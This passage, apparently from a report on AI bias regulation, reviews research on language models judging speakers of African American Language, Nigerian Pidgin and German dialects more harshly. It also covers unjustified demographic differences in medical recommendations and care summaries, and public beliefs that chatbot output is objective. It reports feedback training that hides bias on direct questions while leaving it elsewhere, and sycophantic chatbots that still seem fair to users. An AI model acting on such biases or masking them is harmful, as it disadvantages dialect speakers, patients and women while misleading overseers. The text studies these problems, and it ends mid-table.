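score(*x*) = average over all pairs of log [P(*x* | African American Language) / P(*x* | mainstream American English)]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly to African American Language. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.012 after a tweet and 0.010 after its translation, that pair contributes log(1.2), or about 0.18. The team also got similar results with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, a test that is less rigorous but closer to how people write.

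The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in the dialect, the top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Psychologists have asked Americans for their racial stereotypes several times since 1933, and the models' associations with the dialect were closest to the answers from the 1930s.

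The team then asked the models to make decisions about speakers. The models were less likely to match speakers of African American Language with jobs such as professor or economist than with jobs such as cook or guard, and the strength of a job's association with these speakers explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American Language and 62.1% of those who used mainstream American English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American Language and 22.8% of those who used mainstream American English.

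The absolute conviction rates mean little, because a court would not convict six defendants in ten on the basis of a tweet about bad dreams. But the gaps are informative, because the models had no legitimate reason to treat the two groups differently. The team also tested a more innocent explanation, that models react badly to any unusual spelling or grammar, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard English could account for the results. Single features of the dialect, such as the "be" in "I be so happy", were enough to evoke the stereotypes.

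Training on human feedback made the models' answers to direct questions about African Americans more positive but had little effect on their responses to the dialect. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did, and rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for direct questions, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for the dialect, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. A simpler reading is that the training changed only the answers it targeted. Either way, a developer who tested only the direct questions would have thought the problem was solved.

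### Newer models and other dialects

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are dated. The most recent follow-up, by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada, won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in mainstream American English, African American Language, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models then assessed the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Scoring traits such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable" for each of the 31,200 combinations of sentence, setting and model produced more than half a million observations.

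Testing the Nigerian varieties addresses a weakness in the earlier work. African American Language is both a Black dialect and a low-prestige one, so comparing it with mainstream American English cannot separate racial prejudice from snobbery. Nigerian Standard English is also spoken mainly by Black people, but it has much more prestige than Pidgin. Prestige is therefore the likelier explanation if a model marks down only Pidgin, while race or nationality is likelier if it marks down both. The researchers found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects, so the problem did not end with the models of 2023.

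Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words and not in the text it produces, so ordinary tests of its output will miss it. Whether such a bias can hurt anyone depends on how the software turns probabilities into answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for one prospective tenant and 66% for another who wrote the same message in dialect. If the software always picks the likelier answer, both get a "yes", but with probabilities of 52% and 48% the second tenant would get a "no". If the software instead draws its answers at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots often do, then at 70% and 66% applicants who write in dialect will get about four fewer acceptances per hundred. So a test of outputs can detect any bias that affects people, but it needs many cases,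 including close ones.

Testing probabilities is more sensitive, but outsiders can do it fully only on open-weight models. Hofmann and colleagues often could not get all the probabilities they wanted from GPT-4 because OpenAI restricted access. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) add in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that methods for testing a model do not transfer easily to a chatbot built on it, and that it is unclear how much of the model's dialect bias reaches the chatbot's users.

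Some studies have examined finished replies. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English, then asked native speakers to rate the replies. The models defaulted to standard English, and their replies to the other varieties had persistent problems, including stereotyping. There may be a related effect for gender. Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, reports that chatbots produce less polished workplace writing when a prompt uses phrasing more common among women. Users may want a chatbot to match their tone, but someone who asks for a formal letter should get one, however casually she asks.

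Dialect prejudice in language models extends beyond English and beyond race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models reproduce negative stereotypes about people who speak a regional dialect, as more than 40% of Germans do. The researchers used one task about character traits and another about decisions. According to AIhub, they tested ten models, including GPT-5, on seven dialects, and the bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. This is the reverse of the American result, where naming the group produced praise. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about regional dialects.

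Models also tend to drop a dialect in the text they generate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred to continue in mainstream American English even after a passage in African American Language. This would bother a novelist writing dialogue, or anyone whose meaning the correction changes, though many users may not mind.

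### Accents

Speech adds two more ways to treat people unequally. Software that first converts speech to text discards the accent, but it can make more errors with some speakers than others. A model that processes the sound directly also receives the accent and can respond differently because of it, even when it recognizes every word.

Mishearing is the better documented problem. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that the leading transcription software mishears Black people much more often than White people, and that companies use it to score job interviews, schools to test reading and doctors to record consultations. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English, and dispute the common assumption that newer and larger systems steadily close the gaps.

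Evidence that models react to the accent itself is weaker and depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) played recordings of real speakers to models that process sound directly and measured how much their answers shifted between accents. In a check on 24 speakers from a second collection of recordings, the average shift was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models ranked in roughly the same order of bias in both collections (a rank correlation of 0.76), so a few unusual voices are unlikely to explain the result. Hiring may have produced the smallest shift because developers have focused on it most, or because a review leaves less room for variation than open-ended advice.

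Answers can change without getting worse. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used an LLM as a judge to compare replies to speakers with six accents. The judge rated the replies equally respectful in 88% of comparisons. It picked the reply to the Eastern European speaker as the worst in 52 of 238 groups, compared with about 40 expected under equal treatment, but the differences between accents were not statistically significant overall. The gap was larger for one model, LFM2-Audio, whose replies to the Southern British speaker scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than those to the Eastern European speaker.

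Accent matters even less when a question has a correct answer. In one set of results from *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions ranged from 78.75% to 80.5% across male and female speakers with American, British and Indian accents. Reversing the order of the answer options changed accuracy by up to 5.25 points, so researchers have to control for order here too.

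### Which differences are justified

A fair model may give people different answers when their messages mean different things. In African American Language, "I be having chest pains" means that the pains keep coming back, while "I'm having chest pains" suggests that they are happening now. A medical chatbot should treat the second message as an emergency and ask the first writer how often the pains occur and whether she is having one now. A model that silently "corrected" the first sentence to the second would serve her worse. It would be unfair for the model to give her a shorter answer because it inferred from her grammar that she was uneducated or unreliable. The University of Edinburgh similarly calls it linguistic discrimination to use an accent to infer unrelated traits such as intelligence.

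Tests of medical models also have to distinguish bias from justified differences in care. A 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain should usually get a pregnancy test, and a man with the same pain should not. A patient who is homeless may need somewhere to store insulin before leaving hospital. But if two patients have the same head injury and differ only in income, the richer one has no greater need of a scan. Counting every difference as bias would penalise good medicine, so someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which differences are acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

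A model's own explanation cannot settle whether a difference in the treatment it recommends is medically justified. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how LLMs explain childhood obesity, cites earlier work in which four commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race. If a model recommended different treatment because of such a claim, the medical reason it gave would be false.

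### Emergency patients with different descriptions

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which Nature Medicine published in April 2025, is the largest medical test. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises its design and results. The team presented each of 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions, changing only the patient's description, such as race, income, housing or sexuality. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

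All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the notes described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients with the same symptoms. The differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported them.

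The models recommended more care, not less, for several minority groups. More care can still be worse care, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a patient who came in with a broken wrist may reasonably resent a psychiatric referral. The imaging result is closer to the familiar pattern of disadvantaged groups getting less care, because poorer patients lose a test that might have found something.

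Part of the effect may come from mentioning the label at all. Doctors usually mention a fact because it matters, so if the notes on a wrist injury include the word "gay", a model may treat it as a clinical clue. Whether this makes the test unrealistic depends on how hospitals keep records. If a hospital's system adds such details to every file automatically, the model's input will include them in practice, as it did in the experiment.

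A retest suggests that newer models do not necessarily do better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases that doctors had checked. They presented each case once with no patient label and once with each of 32 labels, 16,500 versions in total. GPT-5's decisions varied by label as much as GPT-4o's had, and on several measures it seemed to be worse.

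The triage test by Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found no significant differences in current models, though it was less precise than their hiring test. It also signalled identity through names, which don't reveal whether someone is homeless or gay. The two findings are compatible if current models have stopped reacting to names but still react to explicit labels. Only a test that used both names and labels on the same cases and models could confirm that.

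Other recent studies mostly find some bias, though not always the same kind. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs doing emergency triage handled missing data and changed conditions better than conventional machine learning, but they also reported bias when they looked at sex and race together. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. Qwen recommended less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients, while Baichuan left ethnic minorities out of invented teaching cases more often than the others did.

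The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it. That figure probably overstates how common the problem is, because researchers who find no bias may have more trouble publishing, and a study counts as positive however small the effect. Several of the 16 studies also concern older models or tasks outside medicine, such as writing letters of recommendation.

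Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the 1,000 emergency cases were real and half synthetic, but no doctor acted on the answers. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a press release from the hospital group that led the study, announced plans to test models in hospitals and measure their effect on real patients. Until those results exist, nobody can tell how many of the unjustified recommendations a doctor would catch.

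### Summaries of care records

Health and care services in the United States and Britain already use LLMs to summarise notes. A busy social worker may read only the summary, so this use can be risky even though it looks safer than having an LLM choose a treatment. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records from a London local authority to test whether models summarise the same needs differently for men and women.

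The test used the "pen portraits" that social workers write when they assess an older person's needs. Rickman started with records on 3,046 people and used Meta's Llama 3 to write a version of each suitable portrait with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He removed portraits that described domestic violence or would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. He also removed any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 6 × 4).

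Rickman compared the summaries' tone, topics and wording. He had planned to measure tone with three programs but dropped one because it gave different scores to the original notes when only the gender changed. If he had kept it, he might have attributed the program's bias to the summaries.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma, released in the same year, showed the largest differences of the four models, which included two from 2019. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative, mentioned physical and mental health more often and described conditions more directly than its summaries of women, which more often played down the women's needs.

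Care services allocate help by need, so men may benefit from more negative summaries. If the notes record that someone cannot wash without assistance, one summary might read "unable to wash independently" and another "manages personal care with support". Both are accurate, but the first makes a stronger case for a daily visit. If women get the second wording more often, they may get fewer visits.

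The test has some limitations. Llama 3 prepared the texts it later summarised, which might have helped it a little, although its cleaned copies were almost identical to the originals. Rickman also left out portraits of more than 500 words because his computer could not process them, and these may well describe the people with the most complicated needs. Both models are small and now two years old. Above all, although the records were real, the summaries were not used in anyone's care, and Rickman did not measure whether they would change social workers' decisions. However, his method is easy to repeat and he has published the code, so a council could run the same test on its own records before buying a product.

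### Reasoning effort as a sign of bias

Some researchers look for bias in how a model reaches an answer. They borrow from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or faces by pressing keys. Most people are slower when the pairing goes against a common association, for example when women and "career" share one key and men and "family" share the other. Psychologists take the delay as a sign of an automatic association.

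Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer something similar to a reaction time. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, a study that Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2026, counted the tokens in those steps. They gave the model lists of words for two groups and two categories, then a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to family and women as related to career". Then they asked it to sort one word. In their illustration, a model spent 64 tokens sorting "Steve" under career when the rule fitted the stereotype, and 192 tokens sorting him under family when it did not. They ran ten such tests with 20 wordings each and measured the size of the effect as:

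*d* = (mean tokens against the association − mean tokens with it) / pooled standard deviation

| Model | Tests with more tokens against the association | Tests with fewer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 9 | 0 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0 | almost none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10 | 0 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 7 | 21.3% |

The table counts only statistically significant differences. For o3-mini the effects were moderate to large (*d* from 0.53 to 1.26), and it used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the association. DeepSeek-R1's effects were smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse pattern on all the race and gender tests, using more tokens on the stereotypical pairings. Its reasoning often included discussion of whether the task was about bias, and the researchers suspect that its safety training caused the reversal.

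Spending more reasoning tokens on a pairing is not, by itself, evidence of unfair output. The rule fixes the correct answer, so a model that sorts Steve under family after 192 tokens is as correct as it was after 64. All five models also spent more tokens when pairing flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which harms no one. The count probably reflects how unusual a pairing is in the training text. Extra reasoning could even be a good sign if the model uses it to override a stereotype. Lee and Lai examined the content of the reasoning but could not use it to explain the differences in token counts.

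The refusals are more worrying because they are part of the models' output. Nearly all of them occurred in the tests on race. About 85% of o3-mini's 761 refusals came when the rule went against the association, which in the race tests meant pairing Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones. By contrast, 84% of Claude's refusals came on the stereotypical pairings. Both models were presumably tuned to avoid offence, yet o3-mini mostly refused pairings that contradicted the stereotype.

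Studies that also test models' decisions provide better evidence that hidden associations matter. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, gave ten models a word-association test and then a set of medical choices. All ten showed bias, most strongly on race and socioeconomic status, and stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices. This is a correlation in simulated tasks, but it links the associations to decisions that could affect a patient.

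Asking the models to reason step by step did not significantly reduce the bias that Jia and colleagues measured. But in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning cut bias scores on a similar test by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied with the model and the type of bias. So a hospital can't assume that a reasoning model will be fairer than an ordinary one. It would have to test its chosen model on matched patient cases and compare the recommendations.

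## Finding out whether people think AI output is objective

The argument for regulation depends both on models being biased and on users believing that a model's answers are impartial because a machine produced them. A model can be biased even if nobody thinks it is neutral. Researchers cannot observe users' beliefs directly, so they infer them from what people say and do, and different methods can give different results for the same person.

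### Ways to measure the belief

The easiest way to find out whether people think AI output is objective is to ask them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with a flattering chatbot, participants rated "how objective the AI chatbot's responses seemed in this conversation" from 1 to 7. A score of 6 might mean that the answers seemed accurate, calm or even-handed. The rating also covers only one conversation, so someone who gives a 6 may still think that chatbots in general are slanted.

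Surveys can also disagree simply because their questions differ. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues reviewed research on how people perceive AI and found a shortage of validated questionnaires, meaning ones that researchers have tested to confirm they measure what they should. Most teams adapt old questions or write their own. One recent exception, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions* (2026), introduced a validated scale for measuring perceived bias in LLMs that give emotional support.

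Interviews let people explain what they mean by a word like "neutral". *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in October 2025 by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. The sample was 27 adults in the US and 26 in India, all of whom followed the news and used a chatbot at least weekly (CNTI, *About This Study*). Each shared their screen for an hour and talked through how they use chatbots. Such a sample can show why people think a chatbot is neutral but not how many people do, so the researchers avoid giving percentages.

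People in interviews may also invent a theory to satisfy the interviewer. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of people interviewed by an AI system, found that they based several of their judgements on beliefs about how the system worked rather than on anything they had seen it do.

A third method is to show people the same text under different labels. Suppose a newspaper columnist and a chatbot both answer a reader's letter, and participants rate how balanced each answer is from 1 to 7. Half of them see the label "human" and half see "AI", whoever really wrote the text. The average ratings (invented for this example) might be:

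| Real author | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Columnist | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Chatbot | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The AI label adds 0.5 points to either text, and only the label can explain this difference because the words are identical. The chatbot's text also scores 0.6 points higher than the columnist's under either label, because it is better or seems so. A researcher who compared only the correctly labelled versions would find a gap of 1.1 points and might attribute all of it to trust in AI. The method's weakness is that participants judge a short text on a problem that isn't theirs, whereas real users choose what to ask and have a history with the product.

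Finally, researchers can study how people use chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse about 141,000 messages from the ChatGPT or Claude histories of 52 consenting Americans, and compared the results with the participants' own descriptions of their habits. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent type of personal request, and participants tended to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot what to think or do. So surveys that ask people about their own behaviour can be badly wrong. But chat logs don't record motives. Someone who asks whether she was unfair to her sister may believe that the chatbot is impartial, or she may have nobody else to ask.

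### What people mean by "objective"

The result of a survey depends on what its respondents mean by "objective". One participant in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* expected an AI interviewer to stick to its script, which is a belief about consistency. Another hoped it would reduce the favour human interviewers show to candidates they have something in common with, which is a belief about impartiality between people. A third complained that the bot had put its own slant on things. They could all be right, since a bot can ask every candidate the same questions, ignore which university they attended and still frame their answers misleadingly.

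Interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* also used the word in several senses. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot be biased, which is a claim about value judgements. Others thought chatbots were balanced because they draw on many sources. Another interviewee worried that a chatbot might secretly promote products, which would make it self-interested even if its politics were neutral.

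If a survey asked all these people whether chatbots are objective, the resulting percentage would be hard to interpret. It would help to ask separately whether a chatbot gives a man and a woman the same advice, whether it favours a political party, whether its owner's interests affect its answers, and whether it would give the same answer tomorrow. Someone could reasonably expect the same answer tomorrow and still doubt the chatbot on the other points.

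### Trusting, using and thinking neutral

Most surveys ask whether people trust or use AI, but neither question shows whether they think it is neutral. Someone might believe that ChatGPT leans left but still trust it to explain a tax form and use it every day because it is quick.

People's use of chatbot news doesn't reliably show whether they trust it. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported in 2026 that 20% of people across the countries it surveyed trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users, which implies that about 11% of respondents were users, since (20 − 17)/(44 − 17) is about 0.11. On that rough estimate, non-users who trust chatbot news make up 15% of the public and users who trust it only 5%, so most people who trust it don't use it.

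Low use doesn't show that people doubt AI's objectivity either. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025, three quarters never got news from chatbots, and fewer than 1% preferred to get it that way. Some of those who never did may think chatbots are perfectly neutral but prefer their usual newspaper.

Perceived neutrality does affect trust, though. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions*, people who perceived more bias trusted the LLM less and saw less benefit in using it. But trust has other sources, and people can keep using a system they know has faults. Well over half of the CNTI interviewees said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at least once, and none of them gave this as a reason to stop using chatbots.

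### When people prefer a machine's advice

The idea that people defer to machines is older than chatbots. Psychologists explain this deference partly by the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine's advice is accurate and fair without examining it. A cue, such as a label or a robotic voice, triggers the shortcut.

S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested this in 2019 with 160 people who made airline reservations through a chat agent. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human. Those who already believed strongly in the heuristic disclosed more to the machine than those who did not, but the belief made no difference when the agent was human. So the heuristic is not universal, and a cue has to trigger it. The experiment also concerned the safety of personal data rather than fairness. A traveller may reasonably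 think that software is less likely than a clerk to steal her card number without thinking that it would treat every job applicant fairly.

Other experiments found both a preference for algorithms and an aversion to them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019. Their participants made numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

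Trust in algorithms also depends on the type of task. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. Describing a task as more quantifiable increased their trust. Difficulty and uncertainty can also make people rely more on algorithms. Bertina and Shakeri cite an experiment in which participants solving word-association puzzles relied on an algorithm's suggestions so much that their results suffered.

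People often ask chatbots for advice about their marriages, although these studies suggest they would prefer a chatbot for numerical questions and a friend for personal ones. One reason may be that they seldom find out when the advice is wrong. A sales forecast can be checked against actual sales, but someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's advice never learns what would have happened otherwise. Bertina and Shakeri discuss research that treats algorithmic advice as a "credence good", like a car repair whose necessity the customer can't check. Users then have to judge the advice by its fluency and confident tone, which LLMs are very good at producing.

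### Evidence for the belief

The clearest statements of the belief come from the CNTI interviews. Many Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators. One called them "nothing but a library", and another used the search chatbot Perplexity to avoid one-sided accounts from officials and news channels. Several Americans thought chatbots were unbiased because they combine sources with different points of view.

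The reasoning behind this is weak. A summary of ten sources can still favour one of them, and only one interviewee wondered how much weight the chatbot gave to each. Many of the Indian interviewees wanted to escape the bias of the mainstream media, although those media wrote much of the text that chatbots learn from. Links to sources also reassured people who never opened them. One American said there was no need to check the sources because it was always possible to do so.

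However, Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues describe their interviewees as divided, and some worried about bias in the chatbots themselves. One heavy user had instructed ChatGPT to be "unbiased", which suggests that this person didn't expect it to be by default. Many of the favourable remarks compared chatbots with the news, and someone who thinks television news is propaganda can call a chatbot less biased without thinking it objective. The same caution applies to a separate study of 20 AI users, reported by the Columbia Journalism Review. All 20 preferred asking an AI to visiting a news publisher, and participants described AI platforms as less biased.

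*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a second piece of evidence, from two experiments on flattering chatbots with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable for some participants, and as unreasonable and unacceptable for the rest. Everyone then wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI.

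The team used an LLM to find the reflections that described the AI as objective, fair, balanced or unbiased. These made up 7% of the reflections by people who had dealt with a flattering AI and 8% of those by the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment on real quarrels, the researchers had fixed each version's verdict in advance, so neither was objective, yet some participants praised each as fair.

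These percentages are a minimum and don't show how common the belief is, because nobody had asked about objectivity and many people who thought the AI fair would not have mentioned it. They also don't show that people thought the AI fair because it was a machine, as the experiments had no human adviser for comparison. But they do suggest that people can still think an AI objective after it gives a one-sided answer. People also trusted the flattering version more without seeming to think it more neutral. Those who had discussed their quarrel with it rated its capability and its morality 8% to 9% higher than the others did, and were 13% more inclined to use it again, but they didn't mention objectivity more often.

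*LLMs as Oracles* does compare AI with a human. The researchers call a request "oracular" if it asks for a verdict on a personal matter, such as "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?", rather than for considerations that would help the user decide. They recruited 520 Americans who faced a decision about work or relationships and had each discuss it with a partner for six to eight turns. They told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. The partner was always an LLM, either GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

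Oracular requests made up 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. About 65% of participants in the AI group and 51% in the human group made at least one such request. The difference was already present in the second message, after one reply from the partner (16.9% and 7.9%).

This comparison has an important flaw, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. To make the "human" convincing, they told the model to act like a person, so the two groups received different replies as well as different labels. As with the honestly labelled texts in the invented example, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the label. A replication in which both groups talked to the same model with the same instructions would isolate the label's effect, although participants might then notice that the "human" wrote like a chatbot.

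Even if the label caused the whole gap, belief in objectivity may not be the reason. People in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI before the conversation, and each standard deviation of warmth in the metaphor was associated with 55% higher odds of making an oracular request. This fits consulting a kind friend better than consulting an impartial judge. People may also demand a verdict from a machine because demanding one from a human stranger would be rude.

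The model's behaviour also affects how often people make oracular requests. The team analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a flattering, a contradicting or a balanced chatbot. Oracular requests made up 5.4% of messages with the flattering chatbot, 5.5% with the contradicting one and 4.4% with the balanced one. All three groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label can't explain this difference.

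### Evidence against the belief

If people automatically took AI output as neutral, they would not see a political slant in it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this in 2025 on a much larger scale than any of the studies above. They put 30 contested political questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of slant, about 18 each. Respondents compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

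Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral. In one answer that respondents saw as left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

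The Democrats' ratings are the most informative. Partisans often think a neutral source is hostile to their own side, so Republican complaints alone would prove little. The same habit would lead Democrats to see a slant to the right, but they mostly saw one to the left, though smaller than the one Republicans saw. In a later run, which Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of five major models. Grok was rated the most left-leaning, although it belongs to Elon Musk, a loud critic of "woke" AI. His reputation couldn't influence the ratings because the models' answers were anonymous.

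Respondents also saw less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral, and Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they seemed unslanted. People who believed that machines are neutral by nature would have had no reason to make such distinctions.

The study shows that people of both parties can recognise political slant in AI output when asked to look for it, but it doesn't show how many notice it in daily life. The researchers told respondents to look for slant, chose topics on which Americans disagree, and placed a second answer beside the first. An ordinary user reads a single answer and is usually thinking about something else. She also knows which company made the chatbot.

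In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 Americans to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers, and to flag any that it did. In 551 conversations, most participants tried topics from their own daily use. They expected to find problems, which is evidence against the idea that the public thinks AI is neutral, although being told to look for problems may have encouraged that expectation.

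Participants often failed to find what they expected, and on average they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards. Ratings rose whether or not they had found a problem, so the increase may have come from time spent with a helpful chatbot rather than the search. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start flagged fewer problems. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and could miss subtler social bias.

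They had little chance of finding the subtler kind of bias by chatting, because a user sees only her own answer and not the one somebody with a different name would have received. Trying both names would usually reveal nothing either. In the callback experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the Black and the White candidate the same answer in 94% of pairs. Someone who swapped the names on ten CVs would have about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of seeing no difference, and if she did see one, she couldn't tell whether it was part of a pattern. Finding no difference is therefore very weak evidence of fairness, but it may still reassure the person who looked.

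National polls in 2026 found that more Americans felt negative than positive about AI. This makes it hard to claim that Americans are in awe of AI, but the polls don't measure whether people think its answers are impartial. Someone who fears for her job, for example, may dislike AI because she thinks it is accurate and tireless.

### Who holds the belief, and how firmly

Some people believe AI output is objective, but far from everyone does, and the belief seems most common among people who use chatbots regularly and distrust the alternatives. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Shreya Dubey and colleagues tested a chatbot that offered four mainstream headlines on climate change and four opposing ones, including claims that climate change is a hoax. In both experiments, with samples of 177 and 58, people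 with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than people with weak ones did. The researchers suspect that the first group thought it fair because it gave their views equal space. If so, their trust came from the chatbot's content and their distrust of the press, and had little to do with the machine heuristic.

Personal experience can weaken the belief that AI is objective. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people of different genders about ChatGPT's answers to gendered and neutral prompts. Non-binary participants in particular received condescending or stereotyped answers. People who don't get such answers have less reason to doubt the model, and they may be the majority.

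Whether people see AI output as objective depends at least as much on the type of question as on the person. People are most ready to treat a chatbot as neutral when it summarises the news or judges a quarrel. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) mentions that about a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to evaluate news sources, for example for reliability. On contested political questions, many Americans of both parties see a slant when asked to look for one. But users could miss unequal treatment by name or dialect for years, because a single answer contains no sign of it.

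Few people seem to hold the belief that AI is objective firmly. Most of the interviewees who called chatbots neutral had not thought much about how chatbots work, and several ran out of reasons when they tried to justify their view. Opinions also change quickly in both directions. A more neutral prompt changed how much slant people saw, and a single session of probing raised their trust. Even a weakly held belief might affect a decision if nothing leads the user to question it.

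## Testing whether trust in AI makes its bias more harmful

The third claim in the argument for regulation is that people's belief that AI is impartial makes its bias more harmful, because they follow biased output more closely or are slower to challenge it. This could be false even if AI output is biased and people think it is impartial, since they might follow a colleague's biased advice just as readily.

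### Separating the advice from the label

Suppose researchers ask people to choose between two equally good candidates, a man and a woman. They assign participants at random to three groups. One group gets no advice. The other two get the same advice in favour of the man, word for word, but one group reads that a human recruiter wrote it and the other that an AI did. The results (invented for this example) might be:

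| Group | Share choosing the man |
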